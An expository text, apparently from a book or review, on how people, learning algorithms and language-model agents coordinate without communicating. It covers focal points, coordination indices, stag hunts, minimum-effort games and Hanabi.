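Labels sometimes help players coordinate. In another of the games, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can play A, B or C. Playing B earns a safe 8 points, but the player can instead use A and C as a code for the two cards, which earns 10 if the partner reads it correctly. As in Cat and Dog, two opposite codes would work equally well. Nearly all the models' programs paired A with 1 and C with 2, and programs from different models averaged 9.5 points when playing together. A method like Other-Play, which ignores labels, would have played B and earned 8.

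The same habit lowers scores when the payoffs favor a different code. In a variant of this game, only the opposite code can earn 10 points every time. Some programs used it, but others kept to alphabetical order, and the average score for programs from different models fell to 6.5.

Hayler and colleagues designed the Semantic Selection game to isolate the clash between payoffs and descriptive cues. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than any other, and the description marks a different lever with a big red arrow. Other-Play would choose the 1.01 lever, since it is the single best option. Players who all followed the arrow could also coordinate, for a slightly lower payoff. Either cue is clear enough alone, but the code agents miscoordinated because they followed different ones. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the best-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow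 in all six runs.

### A shared text about strangers

Developers cannot agree in advance on a code for every situation their agents might meet, but Hayler and colleagues suggest that they could agree on a short text about how to deal with unfamiliar partners and put it in their agents' prompts. Hayler and colleagues call this text a coordination-friendly definition.

Under the version they wrote by hand, an agent should avoid any policy that relies on a signalling code if an equivalent code could replace it. It should also avoid giving different roles to players in identical positions if swapping the roles would work just as well. In Cat and Dog, the first rule excludes using the light, so removing the wall becomes the obvious choice. This is close to what Treutlein and colleagues wanted, because the developers share a general principle rather than a particular answer.

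The definition worked well in Cat and Dog. Code agents from five models had these average scores:

| Who wrote the two programs | Without the definition | With the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Same program for both roles | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Separate programs by the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |

The agents lost nearly half their score when playing with themselves but did much better with strangers. (The middle row includes Claude Opus 4.5, whose separate programs averaged −7.5 without the definition, though on only a handful of pairings.) Text agents also improved. Across all 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, every game with the definition ended with the sure 5 points, compared with an average of 3.3 without it. Showing the models worked examples of good coordination from three other games gave an average of 4.3,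 but with five games per pairing this small improvement could be chance.

Hayler and colleagues also searched for better definitions automatically, starting with five candidates. At each of 20 steps, GPT-5.4 proposed a change to one of the surviving definitions, such as adding, deleting or rewording a point. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote a set of programs for the game, and a critic model revised each program separately until it complied with the definition. Each definition's score was the average result when these programs played with one another. A new definition survived only if no existing one did at least as well on both training games and better on one of them.

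The two training games were Cat and Dog, and Brittle Bridge, in which two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. The winning text is a single sentence, about a third as long as the handwritten version. It favours actions that would be reasonable if the partner interpreted them in any of several plausible ways, and warns against actions that are good only if the partner infers one particular unstated reason. The search used only programs, but this text helped Grok 4.1 Fast more than the handwritten one did when the model played as a text agent. It brought modest gains between programs from different models, but none between separate programs from the same model when the researchers tried it on models other than Grok.

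Outside Cat and Dog, the handwritten definition's effects were more uneven. When text agents played with copies of themselves, it made serious failures rarer in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. For code agents, it clearly helped in only one other game, Semantic Selection, where it led them all to choose the lever with the highest payoff. In the game with cards 1 and 2, where the models had already found a shared code, it lowered the average payoff when different models played together from 9.5 to 7.1, which is below the payoff of the safe option.

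The definition has a different drawback in Brittle Bridge, where one player has to go first but the rules don't specify which. Because the definition discourages arbitrary roles, each player sometimes waited for the other to step onto the bridge. Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, but its average score improved because a stalemate lowers the score far less than a collapse does.

The definition can also stop agents from building a code together. Hayler and colleagues tested a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, in which players can establish a code early on and then use it without penalty. Without the definition, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With it, both pairs removed the wall in every round, which earns a total of 50 points. Off-belief learning, a training method that treats a partner's past moves as if they had been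 random, would make agents just as cautious.

Hayler and colleagues prefer too much caution to fragile codes that can fail catastrophically. Whether they are right depends on the partner. The GPT-5.2 copies failed in 16% of games without the definition, but their average was still far above 50. Programs from different models averaged only 25 points without the definition and 36 with it. The scores varied so much that this difference may not be real, but in both cases those pairs would have done better to remove the wall every time.

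## Matching answers without talking: focal points in people and language models

Two strangers have to meet in New York tomorrow, but they can't communicate and haven't agreed on a place or time. When the economist Thomas Schelling gave this problem to a group of students, the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Schelling (1980) used questions like this in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, to show that people can often coordinate even when the payoffs give them no reason to choose one matching answer over another.

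A library or a bar would work as well as Grand Central if both strangers went there. Two players face the same problem if they win a prize for naming the same number from 1 to 100. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100, as Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. Two players who chose at random among those three would match a third of the time.

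The payoffs don't favour 50 over 37, but both players know that 1 comes first, 100 comes last and 50 is about halfway, and each can expect the other to notice this. Standing out in this way is called salience, and it can make an option a focal point even if neither player particularly likes it.

The clue has to single out one option. In another of Schelling's questions, two commanders each draw a line on a map to show how far their troops will advance. Each wants as much land as possible, but they avoid a battle only if their lines coincide. Most players on both sides drew the line along the river. The other fifteen drew it elsewhere, and of the 56 ways to pair those from opposite sides, only one gave a match. The map also showed several roads, so a player who decided to follow a road still had to guess which one.

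Extra information can make a clue less obvious. Schelling asked people with imaginary incomes of $100 and $150 to share a $25 tax bill without talking, and 12 of 16 split it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details such as family size and spending habits, most people chose an equal split instead. A clue can also work without being a good reason for the choice. Schelling wrote that "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal". A couple separated in a department store, as Liz and Robert were, can use a sign that tells lost customers to meet at the information booth, however inconvenient the booth is.

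### Measuring agreement

To compare groups, researchers use the coordination index, which is the chance that two people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. If *n* people answer a question and *m<sub>j</sub>* of them choose option *j*, the index is

Σ *m<sub>j</sub>*(*m<sub>j</sub>* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1).

Suppose ten people choose among four options and split 6, 2, 1 and 1. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one person and then another. In 6 × 5 = 30 of these, both people chose the first option, and in 2 × 1 = 2, both chose the second. The index is therefore 32/90, or about 0.36.

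Random choices among four options would match a quarter of the time. Multiplying the index by the number of options gives a normalised index, which is 1.42 here. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and the maximum, reached when everyone gives the same answer, equals the number of options.

### Pick, guess and coordinate

A group might agree simply because its members have the same tastes. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden developed a way to separate taste from strategy in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). Participants first pick whatever they like from a list, and then earn money for correctly guessing what somebody else picked. An option has primary salience if it appeals to many people who are picking what they like, and secondary salience if people choose it because they expect it to appeal to others.

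Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, used three instructions in experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants either picked an option, guessed what a partner would choose, or tried to coordinate with a partner who was trying to do the same. There were 14 questions in each city. These are the average normalised scores:

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
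| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

People who were just picking agreed only slightly more often than chance. In Nottingham, agreement rose mostly when participants began to think about what others would choose. In Amsterdam, guessing others' choices made little difference, and agreement rose mostly when both sides were trying to match. This difference bears on two rival explanations of how people find focal points.

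The first, cognitive hierarchy theory, assumes that people reason to different depths. The least strategic players choose whatever appeals to them. Players one level up expect this and choose the option they think is most popular. Players above them expect that and choose the same option, because the best response in a matching game is to copy the partner. If this is how people coordinate, the answers they give when trying to match should look much like their guesses about what others would choose by preference.

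In team reasoning, a player instead asks which rule would work best for both players if both followed it, and then follows it. "Choose the odd one out" is a good rule whenever exactly one option fits, even if nobody would pick that option for its own sake.

To tell the theories apart, researchers need an option that is distinctive but unpopular. Dutch participants saw a list containing Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, on which Mannheim is the only city that is not a capital. Only 17% chose it when guessing, but 44% did when coordinating, as team reasoning would predict. English participants saw a similar list containing Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, on which Calais is the odd one out. Most chose Paris, 51% when guessing and 61% when coordinating, which fits cognitive hierarchy theory. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that the Dutch experiment strongly supported team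 reasoning and the English one supported cognitive hierarchy theory. The two groups answered different questions, so the contrast need not reflect a difference between Dutch and English people.

Both methods are sensible, but two players who use different ones can give different answers. If one picks the odd one out and the other picks the most famous city, the first says Calais and the second says Paris.

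Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, found that fame can stop people from using the odd one out to coordinate. They gave students in San Diego sets of three names, each made up of two American presidents and a Chinese city, and paid $5 for a match. Each student shuffled a set of cards before looking at them, so nobody could coordinate by choosing the first option. Another group had to pick the name that was different from the others. The table gives the share who chose the city.

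| Options | Guess | Coordinate | Find the odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 46% | 64% | 87% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 51% | 38% | 92% |

When told to look for the odd one out, most students could identify the city. Many also chose it to coordinate when the list included two obscure presidents. When the presidents were Lincoln and Washington, most didn't, and students matched about as often as if they had chosen at random. Gneezy and Rottenstreich suggest that people reason as a team when nothing on the list is famous, but otherwise try to predict which famous name will attract the others.

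*Focal Points Revisited* (2017) raises a more conventional alternative to team reasoning, in which each player assumes the partner chooses at random, then picks the best response to that. This could matter when some matches pay more than others. When they all pay the same, every option is an equally good response to a random partner, so this alternative can't explain why so many students chose Tianjin.

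### What language models find obvious

Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models. Their main analysis covers seven fairly old open-weight models, which anyone can download: three of Meta's Llama models, two of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of OpenAI's GPT-oss models. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

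The models often agreed with one another as much as people did, or more. On the coordination questions, the Llama models averaged 2.24 in Amsterdam and 2.50 in Nottingham, ahead of people in both cities, while the Qwen models were about level with people at 1.92 and 2.14. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, however, people were clearly ahead in Nottingham. (Their commentary also puts people ahead there when the models come from a single family, which is hard to square with the Llama average.)

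The models' lead over people was largest under the "pick" instruction, when nobody was trying to coordinate. The two model families averaged between 1.77 and 2.21, while people were close to chance. This lead is little evidence of skill, because people have different tastes, while repeated runs of one model, or of models from one family, come close to self-play.

The models did poorly on some questions that people found easy. One Nottingham list offered a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. People trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33 out of 5, so two of them would match about 87% of the time. The models scored 2.71, and their most common answer was chocolate. They scored slightly higher, 2.8, when told simply to pick an option.

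People and models also differed on numbers. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people who were guessing tended to choose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. Few people would notice that, let alone expect a stranger to notice it.

Aharon and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort the answers by what might make them stand out: having a property that no other option has, lacking one that all the others have, being in the middle, or being at an extreme. In Amsterdam, people trying to coordinate tended to choose options that lacked a property that all the others had, such as Mannheim. In Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B concentrated on central options, while people used a wider range of cues. This finding is fairly tentative because it relies on GPT-5.2's classifications, and it is not obvious what counts as the middle of a list of prizes.

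Aharon and colleagues ran both GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The higher settings brought no clear gain and sometimes lowered the score. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long, elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. That rule would be reasonable if both players saw the list in the same order, but the order varied. Codes clashed in the light-bulb game for a similar reason, because a model settled on a rule without good evidence that its partner would use it too.

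### Matching each other and matching people

A group's coordination index measures how often its members agree, but not what they agree on. If ten people all say Florida and ten models all say Ontario, both groups have a perfect score, but no person's answer matches any model's.

Something similar happened when the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to coordinate mostly chose Florida, a famous holiday destination, and scored 2.88 on the index. The models tended to choose whichever option came first. When Aharon and colleagues tried a prompt that recommended choosing something entirely different from the other options, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. Their score was then 2.86, almost the same as people's, but a model that chooses Ontario will fail to match most of the people in Nottingham.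 On the list of prizes, the same prompt made winning nothing the models' most common answer and raised their score from 2.71 to 3.25.

Aharon and colleagues measured agreement between people and GPT-oss-120B by pooling the two groups' answers and comparing the pool's index with that of people alone. The table shows how the index changed for the coordination questions.

| | Plain prompt | Odd-one-out prompt | Culture prompt |
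|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | −0.54 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Nottingham | −0.87 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The drop of 0.87 in Nottingham, from an average of about 2.18 to about 1.31, understates how badly people and the model matched each other. If half the pool's answers came from people and half from the model, half of all random pairs would be mixed (one person and one run of the model), a quarter would be two people and a quarter would be two runs. Pairs of people average 2.18, and pairs of runs can hardly average less than 1. For the whole pool to average 1.31, the mixed pairs can have averaged only about 1, which is what they would get by choosing at random.

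However, the plain prompt described the model's partner as another language model, so the task was not to match people. The result shows how far the model's default choices are from people's, not how well it could adapt to them.

The culture prompt comes closer to testing that. For the coordination questions, the model was told that it was from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a human from the same city, and that it should think about what the two of them would like to do or get. This helped the models match one another. On the Amsterdam coordination questions, the Qwen average rose from 1.92 to 2.80 and the Llama average from 2.24 to 2.59, with smaller gains in Nottingham. With the prompt, mixing GPT-oss-120B with people also hurt coordination less, though in Nottingham the mixed pool still did clearly worse than people alone.

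The prompt helped most clearly on a list of times in the week, from which people usually chose Saturday night. Without the prompt, the models split between two answers. With it, nearly all of them chose Saturday night, and they scored 4.74. The prompt changed both the partner and the advice about culture, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped. Telling the models only that their partner is a person would be a useful comparison.

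A model can also rely too much on cultural associations. At high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from the list of years because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. It also often chose red from a list of colours because red is the club's colour. A local football fan might make the same connection, but the year 2000 stands out to people who know nothing about football.

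### When one player has slightly more to gain

In the matching questions above where players won the same prize, neither had a reason to prefer one match to another. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) reports that players often coordinated on salient labels when payoffs were equal. But when the two players stood to gain very slightly more from different matches, the labels lost much of their effect and players often failed to coordinate.

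Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *Web Appendix* gives the instructions for a game in which people imagined being paired with a University of Chicago student and chose between two skyscrapers, the Sears Tower and the AT&T Building. Suppose, for illustration, that both players earn about $100 if they choose the same building, but the first earns an extra dollar at the AT&T Building and the second an extra dollar at the Sears Tower. A player who expects the partner to choose at random will choose the building with their own extra dollar, so two such players choose different buildings. A player who expects the partner to do this will choose the partner's preferred building instead. If both reason that way, they again choose different buildings. Both would earn far more if they ignored the extra dollar and chose the more famous building.

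Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested whether higher stakes would make people more careful. In games with equal payoffs, more players chose the salient option as the stakes rose. In games with unequal payoffs, higher stakes made no difference. Coordination stayed close to what players would achieve by randomising in equilibrium, which for the skyscraper payoffs just described means matching about half the time.

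These are no longer common-payoff games, so the failures are not pure miscoordination, but they still matter for people who share a goal only approximately. Bhaskar showed that a small conflict of interest can help players who meet repeatedly. In a single round with no communication, however, it gives each player a reason not to follow the only clue they share.

Schelling had been more optimistic. In a version of heads or tails where each side of the coin favoured a different player, 16 of 22 people in one role and 15 of 22 in the other chose heads. If paired at random, they would have matched 58% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. His samples were small and informal, and some of his other questions contained stronger clues, such as alphabetical order.

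A strong enough clue can help players coordinate even when their interests conflict more. Aharon and colleagues used a game in which two players separately assign discs on a board either to themselves or to each other. If they agree about a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. The obvious compromise is to give each disc to whoever is closer to it. Across the games, pairs of university students earned a combined 51 points, but the total rose to about 61 when GPT-oss-120B was paired with the students' recorded choices. The model's assignments were close to the compromise, and the students' choices were close enough to it that the two sides disagreed less often.

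## When the best joint plan is risky: stag hunts and minimum-effort games

Focal points matter most when several matches are equally good. If one match is plainly better, two players with the same goal should need no outside clue. Economists call the simplest case Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low, and each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Almost anyone would choose High, but that choice is surprisingly hard to justify using best responses alone.

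High is the best response to a partner who chooses High, and Low is the best response to a partner who chooses Low. Each of us should therefore choose High if we expect the other to, but neither of us has a reason to start by expecting High rather than Low. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, use a game of this form to point out that both matching outcomes are equilibria, although only one is optimal.

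Team reasoners avoid the circularity by asking which rule is best for the pair. A player can also treat the partner's choice as uncertain. If the partner chooses High with probability *q*, High earns 2*q* on average and Low earns 1 − *q*, so High is better when *q* is above one third. A player who has no idea what the partner will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, should choose High. With other payoffs, this second argument can favour the worse match.

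### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In a stag hunt, two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses these payoffs to test language models:

| | Second hunter: Stag | Second hunter: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunter: Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
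| First hunter: Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matches are equilibria. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to compare them. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if no player does worse in it and at least one does better. Here, hunting the stag together payoff-dominates hunting hares.

Risk dominance depends on how much each player loses by deviating from an equilibrium while the other player stays. Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses, and the equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other. A hunter who deviates from the stag equilibrium loses 4 − 3 = 1, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who deviates from the hare equilibrium loses 2 − 0 = 2, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4, and the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. Because the game is symmetric, this means hare is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to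 choose either. Stag is better only if the partner chooses it with probability above two thirds.

In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, but by 1995 Harsanyi had changed his mind and favoured risk dominance.

### Sharing the catch

In the stag hunt, both hunters most want to catch the stag, but their payoffs can differ. If only one of them hunts it, that hunter gets 0 and the other, who hunts hare, gets 3. A hunter who chooses hare therefore protects only their own payoff. This means the stag hunt is not a common-payoff game, although it is often used as an example of people who want the same thing and fail to get it.

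Suppose instead that they split whatever they catch equally. They still get 4 each from the stag and 2 each from hunting hares together, but each now gets 1.5 if they choose differently. Hunting stag is then better whenever the partner does so with probability above one sixth, so the stag equilibrium is now risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant.

The same is true of every two-player, two-action common-payoff game with two strict equilibria of different value. (An equilibrium is strict if anyone who leaves it alone loses something.) Let both players get *a* if they both choose A and *b* if they both choose B, with *a* greater than *b*. They get *c* if the first chooses A and the second B, and *d* if it is the other way round. Since both equilibria are strict, *c* and *d* are both less than *b*. Leaving A alone costs the first player *a* − *d* and the second *a* − *c*. Leaving B alone costs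 them *b* − *c* and *b* − *d*. The two products are:

- for A, (*a* − *d*)(*a* − *c*);
- for B, (*b* − *d*)(*b* − *c*).

All four factors are positive, and because *a* is greater than *b*, each factor in the first product is larger than the one below it, so A is always risk-dominant. The proof works because a mismatch gives both players the same payoff, which means both equilibria are compared with the same two mismatch payoffs. In the ordinary stag hunt, a mismatch is much worse for one hunter than for the other.

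Cautious strangers can still miscoordinate. Suppose matching on A gives both players 10, matching on B gives both 9, *c* is 0 and *d* is 2. Against a partner who picks at random, the first player averages 5 from A and 5.5 from B, while the second averages 6 from A and 4.5 from B. If both reason this way, the first chooses B, the second chooses A, and both get 2.

### A third action brings the risk back

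Claus and Boutilier's climbing game has three actions, and both players get the number shown:

| | B: High | B: Middle | B: Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: High | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A: Middle | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| A: Safe | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If the players could choose only High or Middle, the derivation above would apply, and High would be the better choice for A whenever B chose it with a probability above 47%. If A can also choose Safe but still expects B to choose High or Middle, High beats Safe only when B chooses High with a probability above 77%. This is close to the 75% that Alice needed before using the light in Cat and Dog. If B picks one of the three at random, A averages −6.3 from High, −7.7 from Middle and 3.7 from Safe.

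Claus and Boutilier had two simple learning programs play the game. Each program started by choosing actions almost at random and gradually favoured those that had scored well. At first both mostly played Safe, which scored 5 points. B then learned that playing Middle scored 6 while A kept playing Safe, and when A switched to Middle too, the score rose to 7. They stayed there because a player who tries High alone lowers the score from 7 to −30. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls the cause relative overgeneralisation, meaning that an agent unsure what its partner will do averages over the possibilities and so undervalues the action that the best plan requires.

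Claus and Boutilier also tested programs that learned the value of every combination of actions and counted the partner's past choices, but the extra information about the partner did not help much. Such a program can learn that the payoff is 11 when both choose High and still avoid High, because it weights that payoff by how often the partner has chosen High so far.

A more optimistic learner might avoid settling on the safe plan. Claus and Boutilier tested this in a related game with two best plans worth 10 each, a safe plan worth 2 and a penalty of 10 for mixing the best plans. Ordinary learners sometimes ended up with 2. Learners that judged each action by its best possible result also did badly, because each could pursue a different best plan. Learners that weighted the best result by the estimated chance that their partner would choose the matching action reached 10 every time.

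These algorithms are old and very simple, but *QSIM* (2026), which introduces a newer learning method, reports that many algorithms still settle for safer outcomes in the climbing game. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves a related result for large populations playing two-action coordination games. In the long run, sufficiently risk-seeking learners settle on the equilibrium that pays most, while sufficiently risk-averse learners settle on the one with the best worst case, when the two differ.

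Bold agents are not always the better design. Boldness helps if the partner is bold too, which is easier to arrange with a copy than with a stranger. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) trained agents to be averse to risk and to allow for imperfect choices. Their agents were competitive in self-play and much more robust in cross-play than agents trained towards a Nash equilibrium.

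### Fifteen people and the lowest effort

Having more players can also make the best plan risky. In Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), groups of 14 to 16 people played a minimum-effort game for ten rounds. Each person chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

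Everyone earns $1.30 if all choose effort level 7, and $0.70 if all choose level 1. Someone who chooses 7 when the lowest choice is 1 earns $0.10. Everyone choosing the same level is an equilibrium, whichever of the seven it is, because a player who goes above the others gains nothing, and one who goes below them loses more than they save.

In the first round about a third of the players chose 7 and hardly anyone chose 1. But a single low choice sets the minimum for the whole group, and players who had chosen more cut their effort in later rounds. The minimum fell to 1 in every group within a few rounds, and by the tenth round 72% of players were choosing 1. Fixed pairs playing the same game mostly reached 7.

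A simplified calculation shows why group size matters so much. Suppose each of the other players independently chooses 7 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise. In a group of *n*, choosing 7 beats choosing 1 only if *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup> is above one half, so *q* has to be above 50% in a pair and above 95% in a group of fifteen. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, likewise attributes the pattern to players' uncertainty about one another, and notes that traditional refinements of equilibrium do not explain it.

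Because players pay for their own effort, their interests are not identical. Someone who puts in less effort than the others earns more than they do in that round. Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a version in which effort was free, so everyone's pay depended only on the minimum. In this true common-payoff game, most people chose 7 immediately, and nearly all did within five rounds. This version is also easy, because choosing 7 can never reduce a player's pay.

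A harder version would keep the cost of effort but have fifteen people pool their earnings and divide them equally. Choosing 7 instead of 1 would then cost each member only 4 cents if somebody else chose 1, and gain each member $1.16 if everyone else chose 7. By the same calculation, choosing 7 would still be worthwhile only if each of the others chose 7 with a probability above 78%. So identical payoffs reduce the risk in a large team but do not remove it, even with only two actions to choose from. The original experiment shows how quickly the best plan can collapse, but its private costs probably made the collapse worse than it would be in a team with one shared goal.

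### How sure people need to be

More recent research on people in stag hunts looks at the size of stag's basin of attraction, or the range of beliefs about the partner that make stag the best response. In the table above, stag is the best response only when the partner's probability of choosing stag is above two thirds, so its basin is one third of the range. Dal Bó and colleagues (2021), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined eight earlier experiments with a new one and found that people choose stag more often when its basin is larger. But risk dominance did not reliably predict whether most people would choose stag, since a majority sometimes chose it when it was not risk-dominant and sometimes failed to when it was.

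In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025) let players change the basin. Over 600 people played repeated stag hunts in pairs, and before each round they could pay to raise the reward for choosing the team task together. The team task pays *T* when both players choose it and *M* to a player who chooses it alone, while the safe task pays *I*. The team task is therefore worth choosing when the partner chooses it with a probability above (*I* − *M*)/(*T* − *M*). Each investment raises *T*, which lowers this threshold.

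Most pairs coordinated on the team task but invested too little, and the baseline rate of full efficiency was 43%. Part of the shortfall came from a conflict of interest, because the investor paid the whole cost and the partner shared the benefit. A one-standard-deviation increase in a pair's average score on a test of reading other people's mental states raised the pair's chance of full efficiency by about five percentage points.

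Cooperation also depends on how the game is presented and which outcomes involve a loss. In one-shot stag hunts in *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, between 77% and 99% of people cooperated, depending on where the losses were.

### People with AI partners

Only a few experiments have had people play these games with AI partners, and none of those described here used a common-payoff game with a safe third action. Two used ordinary stag hunts, and in both, stag and hare had the same expected payoff against a partner who chooses by coin toss. This makes them fairly mild tests of whether people will take a risk on a machine.

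In Karpus, Krüger and colleagues' *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), 205 people played a stag hunt once, with either a person or an AI agent built to imitate human choices. Cooperation was 86% with a person and 80% with the AI, a difference small enough to be chance. Similar shares predicted that their partner would cooperate, 78% with a person and 79% with the AI. But among those who predicted cooperation, 98% cooperated with a person and 91% with the AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute this gap to lower confidence in predictions about the AI, and confidence matters as much in a stag hunt as the prediction itself.

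A larger experiment, reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer difference. ChatGPT made decisions for some participants, who kept the resulting payoffs. Partners chose stag 76% of the time when a person made the other player's decision and 70% of the time when ChatGPT did. ChatGPT always chose stag, so anyone who chose hare against it earned 5 units instead of 8. Participants could not learn this because they got no feedback between games. The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT.

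This kind of reluctance may not last. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people who could chat with their partner before every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated about 8 percentage points more with an AI than with another person. But the prisoner's dilemma has a stronger conflict of interest than the stag hunt, and the chat could have reassured people in a way that Dvorak and colleagues' design did not allow.

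The nearest evidence for minimum-effort games concerns people whose teammates may take advice from an AI. Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, reports that participants who could not use AI put in less effort, and expected less effort from their group, when they knew that other members might consult it. The share of people willing to match others' effort remained largely stable, which suggests that their expectations changed more than their willingness to coordinate.

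Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, tested more pairings, but they simulated the humans with programs that followed a psychological model in which losses count for more than equal gains. The researchers say they did not intend the model to predict how people and AI systems will behave.

Dvorak and colleagues included one game with identical payoffs, though it had no risky best plan. Two players chose from Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars and Saturn, and each earned 5 units for a match and 2 otherwise. People chose the most popular planet 69% of the time with a human partner and 60% with ChatGPT, which rarely chose it. ChatGPT's involvement raised average payoffs in the stag hunt, where it reliably picked the better option. It lowered them in the planet game, where no option was better and matching required predicting what people would pick.

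## Hanabi: hints that mean more than they say

Unlike the players who had to choose the same planet, players of the card game Hanabi can communicate, but only through a small supply of hints with fixed literal meanings, so skilled players use hints to convey more than the literal meaning. The team shares one score, which makes Hanabi a common-payoff game. AI researchers use it as a standard test of whether agents can cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

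### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The team tries to build one pile per colour, from 1 up to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's hand except their own. In the two-player game, which most of the research uses, each player holds five cards.

On each turn, a player does one of the following:

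- play a card, which joins its pile if it is the next number in that colour and otherwise costs the team one of its three lives;
- discard a card, which earns back one of the team's eight hint tokens;
- spend a hint token to name a colour or a number and point to every card in the partner's hand that matches.

Anyone who plays or discards a card draws a new one. The score is the number of cards on the piles, so the maximum is 25. Under the standard rules a team that loses its third life scores zero, but some researchers let it keep its points.

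Players have too few hints to tell each other everything. A two-player team that reaches 25 points can give about 30 hints at most, but naming the colour and number of 25 cards one at a time would take 50. Although one hint can point to several cards, players also have to infer things that nobody has told them.

### One hint, two readings

Many human players follow the Good Touch principle, a convention of giving hints only about cards that the team will eventually play. Suppose the red pile has reached 2 and my partner tells me that one of my cards is red. The literal hint allows any red card, but if my partner follows Good Touch, the card must be a 3, 4 or 5, because the team has no use for another red 1 or 2.

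The convention is risky if only one player follows it. Hayler and colleagues describe a game between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three numbers. The yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held the red 1, which the team needed, and a spare yellow 1, which an earlier hint had marked as a 1. Gemini gave the hint "1", which pointed to both cards. It expected GPT-5.2 to notice that only the red card was newly marked and play it. GPT-5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner would not hint at duplicates of cards already on the table, so it took both 1s to be playable. It played the older one, the spare yellow 1, and lost the team's only life.

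Both models read the hint sensibly, and either reading would have worked if both had used it. If Gemini had followed Good Touch, it could have said "red", which would have pointed to only the right card.

### Playing with copies, strangers and people

Agents trained by self-play do extremely well at Hanabi with copies of themselves. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* showed that this success is a poor guide to how well they play with other partners. Hu and colleagues used SAD, a strong self-play method of the time, to train 12 agents that differed in their random starting points and in the layout of their neural networks. They did the same with Other-Play, which shuffles the partner's labels during training. In Hanabi it shuffles the colours, since swapping red and blue throughout leaves the game unchanged. They also tried an extra training task in which agents predict whether their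 own cards are playable.

| Training method | Average with itself | Average with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

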